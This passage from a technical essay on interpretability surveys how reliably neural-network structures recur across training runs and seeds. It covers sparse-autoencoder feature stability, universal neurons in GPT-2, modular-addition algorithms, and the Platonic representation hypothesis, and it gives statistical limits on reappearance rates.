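| MultiBERTs | BERT, which fills in blanked-out words | 25, all of one size | 28 for five of the runs; only final weights for the rest |
| Stanford GPT-2 runs | GPT-2, which predicts the next word | 10, across two sizes | 600 per run |
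| *PolyPythias* | Pythia, which predicts the next word | 50, ten at each of five sizes | 154 per run |

MultiBERTs has the most runs of a single size, so it gives the best estimate of how often a structure appears in finished models. The Stanford runs suit questions about when a structure forms. The 154 checkpoints in PolyPythias cover step 0, the powers of two from 1 to 512, and every thousandth step up to 143,000. Its models have between 14 million and 410 million weights, which is small by current standards. Another family has ten runs at 7 billion weights, but its checkpoints are not public. The main PolyPythias runs change the starting weights and the batch composition together, so on their own they can't show which caused a difference.

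*PolyPythias* found that training followed much the same course across seeds. Test accuracy began to improve at around step 1,000 in every size of model. The paper also used probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. Across seven such tasks, the probes' scores rose quickly between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and varied little between seeds. This shows that the same information becomes available at about the same time in each run, but not that the same neurons or circuits carry it.

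Individual answers varied more than accuracy did. To measure this, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two models for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

On two sets of science questions, agreement between runs peaked at a kappa of about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. Agreement may peak early because the models are still simple then, relying mostly on how common each word is.

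The researchers compared each run's final accuracy on four tasks with that of the other runs of the same size, and flagged any run more than 2 standard deviations from the mean. Of the 50 runs, they flagged only two, seeds 3 and 4 at the 410-million size. These were also the only runs with sudden spikes in the training loss, so something probably went wrong in them. But the rule can miss bad runs, because poor runs increase the standard deviation they are measured against. For example, among ten runs, two can never both fall more than 2 standard deviations below the mean on the same task.

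Outliers matter because an accident is defined by comparing equally good networks. If a structure is missing from a run whose training went wrong, its absence is weak evidence about whether successful runs need it. Researchers should choose the rule for excluding runs before they look for the structure. Otherwise, they could discard whichever runs don't fit their conclusion.

### How many runs are enough

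The run in which the researcher first found the structure doesn't count towards its reappearance rate, because the researcher chose to study the structure after seeing it in that run.

Let r be the true reappearance rate, meaning the share that an endless series of reruns would give. If the runs are independent, the probability that N of them all lack the structure is

(1 − r)^N

The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with N absences is the one that makes this probability 5%. Solving for r gives the 95% limit:

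highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

If a structure is absent from all four other runs, the 95% upper limit on how often it forms is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53%. A structure that forms in about half of all runs could therefore be absent from all four by chance. The same reasoning gives a lower limit of 0.05^(1/N) for a structure that is present in all N other runs.

| Other runs | If absent from all, the rate may be as high as | If present in all, the rate may be as low as |
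|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 47% |
| 9 | 28% | 72% |
| 24 | 12% | 88% |
| 95 | 3% | 97% |

The first three rows correspond to one size of the Stanford runs, one size of PolyPythias and the whole of MultiBERTs. Bringing the upper limit below 10% takes 29 other runs. Mixed results give even less precise estimates. If six of nine other runs contain the structure, the standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from 30% to 93%, so it would be an overstatement to say that the structure appears in about two thirds of runs.

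These limits assume that the researcher chose the structure before looking at the reruns. Someone who searches thousands of features for ones missing from other runs will almost always find some. If 10,000 features each had a 50% chance of appearing in any given run, about 625 would be absent from all four other runs. A structure found this way needs testing on fresh runs. Extra checkpoints from the same run don't help, because they share its history.

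### When the tool is the source of the difference

Comparing runs requires a way to tell whether a new network contains the structure. Many researchers look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that breaks a model's activations into many rarely active features. An SAE is useful because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. But its weights also start out random, so a feature may be an accident of the SAE's training rather than the model's.

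An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes the model's activations at one layer, which in the smallest GPT-2 model are 768 numbers for each word or word fragment, and computes a strength for each of its own features, of which there may be 16,384. Most of the strengths are zero. The decoder gives every feature a direction in the model's activations and rebuilds the original numbers by adding the directions up:

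rebuilt activations = strength 1 × direction 1 + strength 2 × direction 2 + … + constants

Training adjusts both parts to make the rebuilt activations as close as possible to the originals. A TopK SAE ensures that few features are active by keeping only the k largest strengths and setting the others to zero. An older type uses the ReLU function and penalizes the sum of the strengths (an L1 penalty). The model stays frozen, so its history can't explain a difference between two SAEs trained on it.

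Two SAEs can differ and still be equally good. Suppose that some of the activations lie in a plane, spread evenly in all directions, and that an SAE has three features available for them. It can place the three feature directions 120 degrees apart. Every point in the plane then lies between two of these directions and can be produced by adding positive amounts of those two. Rotating all three directions by 60 degrees, together with the matching parts of the encoder, leaves the loss exactly the same because the activations are spread evenly, but each direction now points halfway between two of the old ones. The random initialization determines which orientation the SAE learns.

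To compare SAEs, researchers usually measure cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A common threshold for a match is 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees. Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.04, so chance almost never produces a match. In the example, each new arm has a cosine of 0.5 with its nearest old arms, so all three features would count as missing, although both SAEs describe the same plane.

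In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how much an SAE's features depend on its starting weights. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of a Pythia model with 160 million weights, using the same data in the same order and changing only the SAEs' starting weights. They then paired the features one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder's weights and once using the decoder's. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of features met this test. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, the figure was 30%.

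Training more SAEs recovered some of the missing matches, but far from all. With nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these features were easy to interpret, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A researcher who found such a feature in one model but not in another might easily conclude that the models had learned different things about legal text, even though a second SAE on the first model would have missed it too.

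A much smaller SAE gave far more consistent results. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to sort the sentences a model writes while reasoning into a few types. They trained a 15-feature SAE five times on a model with 7 billion weights. Across the ten pairs of SAEs, an average of 93.3% of the features matched (14 out of 15), and the mean cosine was 0.886.

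In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained SAEs of three widths on a Google model that turns texts into lists of numbers, and repeated the training once at each width with a new seed. The share of features with a match fell from 91.8% at 512 features to 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. With one repeat per width, the exact figures are uncertain. Width may also not explain the whole drop, because the widest SAE could use 64 features at a time while the others could use 32, and Paulo and Belrose found that allowing more active features lowers the match rate by itself.

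The two groups draw different conclusions from this decline. Paulo and Belrose write that SAEs seem to diverge as they grow, and that their features are best treated as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than as the model's true features. Peng and colleagues argue that a fixed set of basic features exists and that larger SAEs find more of it, starting with the most common. In their table, the number of matched features grows from 470 to 3,564 and then to 17,856, even though the percentage falls. They also found that 72.6% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAE had a match in every larger SAE they trained on the same model. These results suggest that a core of features is reproducible, but we can't safely assume that a given feature from a large SAE belongs to it.

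A shared seed can create a false impression of agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in its public Gemma Scope collection used the same seed. Other researchers had used these SAEs to match features between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think the matches probably depended on the shared seed.

### Ninety-six SAEs on one model

Comparing two SAEs gives an overall match rate but little information about any single feature. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (June 2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of the same GPT-2 model. Each had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at a time. All were trained on the same activations in the same order, so only their starting weights differed.

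The researchers took one SAE as the reference and calculated a reappearance rate for each of its features:

reappearance rate = (number of other SAEs with a feature whose cosine with this one is at least 0.7) / 95

This rule lets several features share one match, but one-to-one pairing gave almost the same results. The mean rate was about 0.75. The researchers called a feature stable if its rate was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05 (no more than four of the 95 other SAEs). Two of the study's tables give slightly different shares for what appears to be the same setting: about 45% or 52% of features were stable, and 8% or 10% were unstable. The rest, around two fifths, fell between the two limits.

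Automatic descriptions of the unstable features mostly concerned spelling patterns, such as words that begin with "Tor". Stable features more often responded to phrases and their meaning, such as "so as to" and other expressions of purpose. Unstable features were also active less often, on 0.18% of the words and word fragments in the test text, compared with 0.44% for stable features.

To find out how much each group matters, the researchers switched off some of the features and had the SAE rebuild GPT-2's activations without them. They then measured how accurate the rebuilt activations were and how well GPT-2 predicted the next word when it used them in place of the originals. Because unstable features are active less often, the researchers switched off four of them for every stable one, which more than makes up for the difference. Losing the unstable features still had only a small effect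 on both measures, much smaller than losing the stable ones, so rarity alone doesn't explain the result.

Unstable features still have some reproducible structure. Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether the unstable features of different SAEs lie in the same subspace, meaning the same limited set of dimensions within the 768. They took the main dimensions along which one SAE's unstable features vary and measured how much of the variation in another SAE's unstable features these dimensions captured. It was nearly as much as the second SAE's own main dimensions captured. The shared subspace is like the plane in the star example, which is reproducible even though the arms are not.

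To check that this mechanism could produce the pattern, the researchers built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrestricted directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 with almost every seed but the 20 only about a quarter of the time, even though the SAEs recovered much of the plane. The experiment shows that crowding into a few dimensions is enough to make features unstable, but not that it causes the instability in GPT-2. The evidence from GPT-2 is also weaker than the word "subspace" may suggest. The model's unstable features spread over the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, and two sets of that many dimensions would overlap considerably in any case.

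Longer training of the SAEs did not eliminate unstable features. Their share levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion words and word fragments. The type of SAE mattered more. With the L1 penalty and a similar number of active features, only 0.3% of features were unstable, but the SAE captured 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for the TopK version. The total number of features had no consistent effect. As it rose from 16,384 to 65,536, the unstable share fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of a Pythia model. The decline that Peng and colleagues found should therefore not serve as a general rule.

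A feature with a high reappearance rate in this study is stable across SAEs, which doesn't make it stable across models. All 96 SAEs examined the same GPT-2 network, and retraining that network could still remove the feature. Anyone who compares retrained models with SAEs is measuring both kinds of variation at once. If the two are independent, the chance of finding a feature in a new model is

chance of finding it = chance that the model has it × chance that the SAE finds it when it is there

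Suppose that every retrained model has a certain feature, but an SAE finds it only 30% of the time. With one SAE for each of four new models, the probability of missing it in all four is 0.7^4, or 24%. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the feature was an accident of the first model's history. Training ten SAEs on each model would reduce the chance of missing the feature in a given model to about 3%. (Features from separately trained models also need a way of matching that doesn't rely on comparing their directions as they stand.)

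Gerasimov and colleagues also made a single SAE more reliable. They pooled the features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, built a new SAE from the features that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. The new SAE captured almost as much of the variation as an ordinary SAE, with far fewer unstable features.

### Comparing with an untrained model

An SAE can also find features that don't come from the model's training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of these versions were the models before training. In others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance.

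They then tested how easy the features were to interpret by having a language model describe each one and measuring how well a model could use the description to recognise text that activates the feature. In many settings, the random models' features scored about as well as the trained models', especially at the larger sizes. Scores fell almost to chance only when they replaced the trained model's usual representation of each word with new random numbers each time.

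A likely explanation is that text already has a structure that suits an SAE, because most words are rare, and a random network preserves some of it. The features of the random models mostly responded to one word or a few. Features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, which suggests they were more abstract. The interpretability scores did not reflect this difference. A clear description is therefore poor evidence that a feature came from training, especially if the feature responds to a single word.

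Reappearance rates distinguish trained models from random ones better than feature descriptions do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a GPT-2 model with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, leaving most features unstable, although many still had convincing descriptions.

### Ruling out the tool first

Retraining an SAE costs much less than retraining the model that it examines, so these checks should come before any claim about the model's history:

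1. Keep the model frozen and retrain the SAE with at least nine new seeds. Record how often the feature returns.
2. If it rarely returns, check whether the new SAEs cover the same subspace with different directions.
3. Train the same kind of SAE on a copy of the model with random weights, and see whether similar features appear there.
4. When using published SAEs, find out whether they share a seed.
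5. Look for the feature without an SAE, for example by training a probe on examples that do and don't have the property.
6. When comparing retrained models, train several SAEs on each and use the match rate within one model as the baseline.

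## Matching structures across runs, and what recurs

Estimates of how much structure recurs across runs vary greatly, and much of the disagreement arises because studies use different rules for what counts as the same structure.

### Why raw weights cannot be compared

An invented network with two ReLU neurons can compute the absolute value of a number:

output = ReLU(1 × x) + ReLU(−1 × x)

The first neuron handles positive numbers and the second handles negative ones. Swapping the neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the incoming weights from (1, −1) to (−1, 1). The output stays the same, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. But the two sets of incoming weights have a cosine of −1, which means they are exact opposites. Averaging the two sets makes both incoming weights zero, so the output is zero for every input. So there can be a large loss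 barrier between a network and a reordered copy of itself.

The n neurons in a layer can be arranged in n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1) without changing the function the network computes. For three neurons this is 6. In the larger of the two GPT-2 models mentioned earlier, each layer has 4,096 neurons, and 4,096! has more than 13,000 digits. Each layer can be reordered independently, so the number of equivalent networks is the product of these counts over all layers. Random initialisation makes every ordering equally likely, so two runs that learned exactly the same features would almost certainly have them in different positions.

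### Four ways of matching

The most direct solution is to compare activations instead of weights. Researchers run both networks on the same inputs and calculate the correlation between a neuron v in one network and a neuron w in the other:

correlation = average of (v − mean of v)(w − mean of w) / (standard deviation of v × standard deviation of w)

The neuron with the highest correlation is the candidate match. This measure ignores the neurons' effects on the output, so two neurons that respond to the same words will match even if one makes a prediction more likely and the other makes it less likely. It also misses features that don't line up with single neurons. Suppose a feature has its own neuron in the first network, but in the second network four neurons each carry an equal mixture of that feature and three unrelated ones. No correlation will exceed 0.5, even though the second network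 may contain the feature in full. False matches are also possible, because the best of tens of thousands of candidates may look fairly similar without being a real counterpart. A correlation therefore means little without a baseline.

Permutation alignment finds the one-to-one pairing of all the neurons in a layer across two networks that gives the highest total similarity, then reorders the second network to match. The researcher can then compare the weights directly or measure the loss barrier again. In the absolute-value example, alignment would swap the two neurons back and raise the cosine from −1 to 1. But it corrects only the ordering, so it also misses features that several neurons share. It returns a pairing even for networks with nothing in common, and no one-to-one pairing fits well when one network uses two neurons for something that another does with one. If neurons are matched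 by their weights, reordering one layer also changes the weights to be matched in the next. In a deep network, the program usually finds a good pairing but can't guarantee that it is the best, so Kwok and colleagues could not rule out a better one.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) doesn't look for individual counterparts. Let X be a table of the first network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let Y be the same table for the second network. After shifting every column to have a mean of zero, the linear version is

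CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ᵀ exchanges a table's rows and columns, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The numerator is large when neurons in one network vary together with neurons in the other. Put differently, CKA records how similar each pair of inputs is in each network and measures how well the two records agree. Reordering or rotating the activations doesn't change the score, so a high CKA can't show that the same neurons recur.

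CKA can also be high when little or nothing recurs. Suppose each network has 51 uncorrelated neurons. One has a variance of 100 and behaves identically in both networks, while the other 50 have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to anything in the other network. CKA is then 100² / (100² + 50) = 0.995, although 50 of the 51 neurons differ. CKA can be high even if both networks' activations are independent random numbers. With n inputs and p neurons in each network, it is then about p/(n + p), so with 1,000 inputs it is 0.09 for 100 neurons, 0.5 for 1,000 and 0.8 for 4,000.

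Stitching joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. The researcher inserts a small new layer between them, usually a linear one, and trains only that layer. If the combined network performs almost as well as the originals, the later layers can use what the other network's early layers produce. Correlation, alignment and CKA don't test this, but stitching ignores anything that the later layers don't need. Early layers that represent both the horse and the watermark would work with later layers that rely on either. The new layer may also compute some of what the later layers need, which the researcher can check by stitching in the early layers of an untrained network.

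*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier comparisons, mostly of vision models, whose conclusions seem to conflict. Some found very low similarity between networks with different starting weights. Others found that networks learn the same subspaces but not the same individual directions, or that a linear layer can stitch two networks together with little loss. All of these can be true of one pair of networks. If the second network contains a rotated copy of the first one's features, a neuron-by-neuron comparison will miss the similarity, while CKA and stitching will detect it.

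### How many neurons recur

Research on "universal neurons" in language models started with an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues. They recorded the activations of every neuron in five of the Stanford GPT-2 runs at each of the two sizes, using 100 million tokens (words or word fragments). For each neuron in one run, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the other four.

As a baseline, they mixed the activations of each layer with a random matrix. This keeps nearly all the information but scrambles it across neurons. They then calculated

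excess correlation = average best correlation with a real neuron − average best correlation with a scrambled one

and called a neuron universal if the result was above 0.5. In the larger GPT-2 model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified, a little over 1%. The share was 4.16% in the smaller GPT-2 model and 1.26% in a Pythia model with 160 million weights. A neuron's best correlation varied little between the four comparison runs. The gap between the highest and lowest averaged 0.05 for all neurons and about 0.1 for universal ones, so a neuron with a close match in one run usually had one in every run.

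Universal neurons tend to have large weights and to be inactive most of the time, with occasional strong activations. Most have a clear interpretation. Some respond to a particular word, a position in the text or a topic such as medicine. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, a universal neuron responded most strongly to the letter on its own and less strongly to tokens that begin with it.

The remaining 95% or more of the network may also contain features that recur, because the baseline is designed to test whether individual neurons matter and does not count a feature that several neurons share. Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that no threshold is principled. Some patterns recur across whole populations of neurons. In all five runs of the larger model, neurons that raise the probability of a related set of tokens become more common from about the middle of the network onwards,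 and neurons that lower such probabilities become much more common near the end. These changes happen at almost the same depths in every run.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, used the five smaller models to study when universal neurons form. This table gives the percentage of neurons above each threshold:

| Excess correlation | Step 100,000 | Step 200,000 | Step 300,000 |
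|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.4 | 9.58% | 10.99% | 11.33% |
| above 0.5 | 4.74% | 5.56% | 5.71% |
| above 0.6 | 2.00% | 2.35% | 2.41% |

They conclude that universal neurons emerge early. But their first checkpoint is a quarter of the way through training, so the table shows only that most of these neurons had formed by then. Researchers could look much earlier using the public checkpoints of these runs. The percentages are not directly comparable with the 4.16% above, because Nandan and colleagues judged each pair of runs separately, which is less strict than averaging over four runs, and used only 5 million tokens.

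More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers the figure was above 90%. Neurons in the middle layers were less stable.

Nandan and colleagues tested whether the models use these neurons by setting the neurons' outputs to zero. Silencing the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially and raised the loss, while silencing the non-universal ones had little effect. The comparison is weak because the paper describes no matching of the two groups by number, weight size or activity, and universal neurons are already known to have larger weights. Taken literally, the control result also means that silencing about 95% of the neurons hardly affected the model, which would be more surprising than anything about universality. If the control group was a smaller sample, the paper doesn't give its size.

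Testing layer by layer gave the same ranking, so the difference isn't just due to which layers the universal neurons are in. A fair test would compare each universal neuron with a non-universal one in the same layer that has similar weights and is active about as often. So far, the evidence supports the claim that GPT-2 uses its universal neurons, but not the claim that neurons are more important because they recur.

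### One method with many frequencies

Networks that learn modular addition are small enough for researchers to compare whole algorithms. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by n. With n = 59, for example, 40 + 30 gives 11. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, summarise the first detailed explanation, which Nanda and co-authors published in 2023. The network places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πfa/n, where the frequency f is the number of times the numbers from 0 to n go around the circle. It then adds the angles of the two inputs and gives each possible answer c the score

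score of c = cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

The correct answer scores 1. With n = 59 and f = 1, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.994, so a slight error could change the result. At f = 17, the same wrong answer scores −0.24. If the network adds the scores for both frequencies, the correct answer scores 2 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by seven, scores 1.73.

Adding more frequencies widens the gap, and almost any small set works. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of randomly chosen frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of n. For n = 59, their formula implies at least a 90% chance that eight random frequencies will keep every wrong answer's total more than a quarter below the correct one's. There are 118,755 ways to pick five of the 29 available frequencies. Because 59 is prime, relabelling the numbers can turn any frequency into any other,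 so none is inherently better for the task. The circles and cosine scores therefore recur across seeds, but the frequencies vary.

The architecture determines whether the set of learned frequencies can vary between runs. A network with one hidden layer and a separate input for each number learns every frequency. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, such a network with n = 23 and 512 neurons used all 11 available frequencies, so chance could affect only which neurons carried which frequency. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same even spread of frequencies for n = 15. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a second hidden layer, or a trainable table that converts each number into a list of values, reduces the number of learned frequencies to a handful, but they don't know why. They also found that when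 n is not prime, chance is not the only influence on which frequencies are learned. With n = 66, networks were more likely to learn frequencies that share a factor with 66.

In 2023, Zhong and co-authors reported that networks can combine the two inputs in different ways. In the "clock" version, the network multiplies coordinates to get a point at the sum of the two angles. In the "pizza" version, it simply averages the two points. The average lies in the direction of the mean angle, but its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the inputs are:

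cos A + cos B = 2 cos((A − B)/2) × cos((A + B)/2)

If the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle, their average is at the centre and carries no signal, so the network has to rely on its other frequencies.

Zhong and co-authors distinguished the versions by measuring how much the correct answer's score varies among inputs with the same difference a − b, relative to its total variation. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) quotes their values as 0.85 for a clock network and 0.17 for a pizza network, with a cut-off of 0.6. It also shows that, on artificial data, each version's formulas explained 81% of the variance of the other, so a good fit is weak evidence for either.

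McCracken and colleagues argue that both versions follow one abstract algorithm, which they compare to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows how remainders can identify a number. For example, 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5. Each remainder picks out a group of numbers, and only 14 is in both groups. In the networks, the groups are approximate. A neuron with a given frequency is active for numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle, and the output layer favours the answer that the active neurons' groups share. The researchers tested this on networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. Replacing the neurons with fitted sine waves generally preserved accuracy, and the number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of n, as they had predicted.

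*On the geometry and topology of representations*, a later paper with some of the same authors, makes the stronger claim that the supposed clock networks actually form a pizza in their first layer of neurons. For neurons that share a frequency, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the activations formed the pizza's filled disc. This was true of clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks that add their inputs directly, as well as the clock and pizza models that Zhong and co-authors had published. But networks that receive the two inputs side by side formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which takes four dimensions. The paper places the torus and the disc in the same family of shapes because flattening the torus in a certain way produces the disc.

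Networks that match at this level of description still differ in finer detail. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, every network scored between 0.976 and 0.990 on Zhong and co-authors' measure, so none showed the pizza algorithm's dependence on the distance between the inputs. Whether these networks use the same algorithm as pizza networks depends on how detailed the definition of "algorithm" is.

The original explanation can also be wrong. McCracken and colleagues report that later work refuted Chughtai and colleagues' matrix account of networks that combine rearrangements. Stander and co-authors found that networks trained under identical conditions sort the rearrangements into groups instead. Evidence from other tasks is more favourable to the circles. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) cites reports of similar wave patterns in large language models that do arithmetic.

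### A strange structure that appeared in every run

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared the organisation of entire models. They trained a small language model four times, with new starting weights and a new data order each time. The model had 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads.

For each head and each token in a sample of text, the researchers calculated a susceptibility, a number based on small random changes to the head's weights. If the changes that make the model worse overall also tend to make the token less likely, the susceptibility is negative, which suggests that the head helps predict the token. If those changes tend to make the token more likely, the susceptibility is positive, which suggests that the head works against predicting it. Each token therefore has 16 susceptibilities, one for each head. The researchers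 mapped 260,000 tokens using UMAP, a program that places tokens with similar susceptibilities near each other.

The map had a long, thin body in which tokens of the same type, such as numbers or the ends of words, were grouped together. A fin made of spaces and line breaks stuck out from the body. Tokens in the fin followed other spacing characters, and those further out followed longer runs of them, sometimes hundreds long. The model had apparently learned to count spaces, which nobody had noticed in it before. The fin appeared with all four seeds, although a structure this odd might seem likely to be an accident.

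The way the fin formed was less consistent across seeds. With two seeds, a cluster of spacing tokens separated from the body during training and later rejoined it, while with the other two it never separated. The number of induction heads also differed. These heads help the model repeat sequences from earlier in the text, so that after "the cat" has appeared once, "the" makes "cat" more likely. Two heads did this with the first and fourth seeds, but only one with the second and third. Heads, like neurons, are numbered arbitrarily, but renumbering them doesn't change how many are induction heads.

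The evidence for the fin is limited. It was discovered with one seed and then appeared with three more, which gives a 95% lower limit of only 0.05^(1/3), or 37%, on how often it forms. UMAP can also produce false clusters. The researchers varied its settings over a wide range and discarded any structure that didn't appear throughout, but the fin is invisible in a simpler plot of the three main dimensions of the data. They have not explained how the heads would count spaces.

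Above all, every run used the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. It often turns each space into a separate token, which Wang and colleagues suspect made the fin more prominent. The fin recurs when the seed changes, but it could be an accident of the tokenizer, just as the watermark detector is an accident of the photographs.

### Do networks converge on one representation?

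The boldest claim about recurrence is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and co-authors proposed in 2024. It holds that models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if their architectures, training data and objectives differ. The name alludes to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

There is a good argument for expecting models to converge on similar representations. Photographs and written descriptions are products of the same world, and each further task a model performs rules out some of the many representations that would work for one narrow task. Measurements fit this argument, since models' representations become more similar as their performance rises, even between image models and text models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says researchers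 don't agree on what the models are converging to. If this hypothesis is right, accidents of training history should matter less in more capable models.

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, explain a theorem from *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) about deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. Stochastic gradient descent will bring every layer of one such network into agreement with every layer of another, apart from a rotation, whatever their starting weights and even if they differ in width, depth and training data.

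Most of the solutions with the lowest loss don't have this property, so the agreement comes from the training process and not from the task alone. It requires noise in the training steps, because under perfectly smooth gradient flow the balance between layers keeps its starting value, as in the earlier model that ended at either (2.06, 0.49) or (1, 1). Ziyin and Chuang also identify at least six ways the result can fail. Ordinary networks are not linear, so the proof shows that complete convergence is possible but not that it is common.

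The main empirical challenge is that similarity scores can rise simply because networks are wider or deeper, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows. The random-number calculation for CKA above shows how width can have this effect. Depth has a similar effect if researchers report the best match among all pairs of layers, because deeper networks have more pairs. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that they no longer corresponded between the two networks, recalculated the scores, and used the results as a baseline.

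After this correction, most of the convergence shown by measures of overall arrangement, such as CKA, disappeared. The networks still increasingly matched in which inputs they represented as most similar to a given input (its neighbours), but not in how far away those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the weaker claim that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

This conclusion is also in dispute. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast is hard to interpret. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction, when applied to the best match over all layers, could have removed real convergence. They also note that the original hypothesis claims a very strong form of agreement, but its evidence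 is overlap between neighbours, one of the weaker forms. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts the modest reading that models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data, but objects to inferring a single underlying reality from this.

None of these results can show whether a particular structure is an accident, because two networks can represent largely the same photographs as similar even when only one of them contains a watermark detector.

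### When coarser descriptions must recur more

These studies suggest that coarser descriptions generally recur more. Few individual neurons recur. Networks trained from different seeds use different sets of frequencies, but they all use circles. The map of a whole model looks much the same even when different heads perform the same functions.

Part of this is true by logic. If one description merely leaves out details of another, any two networks that match on the detailed description also match on the coarse one, so the match rate can't fall. If two networks each used five of the 29 frequencies, chosen at random, the chance that they used the same five would be 1 in 118,755, but the chance that they shared at least one would be 64%. Similarly, lowering the threshold for universal neurons from 0.6 to 0.4 raises their share at step 300,000 from 2.4% to 11.3% without any change in the networks.

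The finding that networks learn a single algorithm for modular addition follows partly from how McCracken and colleagues define that algorithm. Their definition allows the approximate groups to be almost any size, and they prove that every first-layer neuron with the right sine-wave form is active on such a group. That part of the algorithm therefore follows once the neurons are sine waves. Two other findings could have turned out differently: training produces sine waves in many architectures, and the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of n.

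Some other coarse descriptions do not recur. Li and colleagues' bracket networks followed different rules, even though all of them were almost perfectly accurate on familiar strings. The dispute over the Platonic hypothesis also shows that "coarse" can mean either larger in scale or less detailed. The overall arrangement of all inputs is a larger-scale property than the neighbours of each input, but on Gröger and colleagues' evidence it recurs less. Matching becomes easier when a description leaves out information, such as the distances to the neighbours, rather than when it covers a larger scale.

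Finding the same coarse structure across runs is informative when the description of that structure fails to match networks it shouldn't match. Controls include untrained networks, networks trained on different data, and shuffled inputs. The scrambled neurons in Gurnee and colleagues' study and the early checkpoints in *Embryology of a Language Model* also serve as controls. In the latter, the map at step 900 showed little sorting by token type, so the method doesn't produce the later layout automatically.

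Researchers who find a structure should therefore look for the most detailed description of it that still recurs across runs, and report how often the controls also match that description. For example, if a neuron in a modular-addition network follows a wave of frequency 17, other runs would also have neurons that follow a single wave, but probably not one with that frequency.

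## Finding leftovers of earlier training stages

A leftover, or vestigial circuit, is a mechanism that was useful early in training and remains in the network although it is no longer needed. Researchers can learn at most that a structure is idle now by studying the finished network, so they need earlier checkpoints to tell whether it was ever useful.

### Dating a structure

The researcher first measures the structure with a number, such as the share of verbs for which a certain head attends most to the verb's object, and plots that number at every checkpoint. Neurons and heads keep their positions within a training run, so the researcher does not need to match them between checkpoints, although a function can still move from one component to another. The researcher also plots a measure of the behaviour that the structure supposedly serves, and of any other mechanism that later takes over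 that behaviour.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, dated events on such curves by finding the sharpest upward bend:

break = the step t at which [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)] is largest

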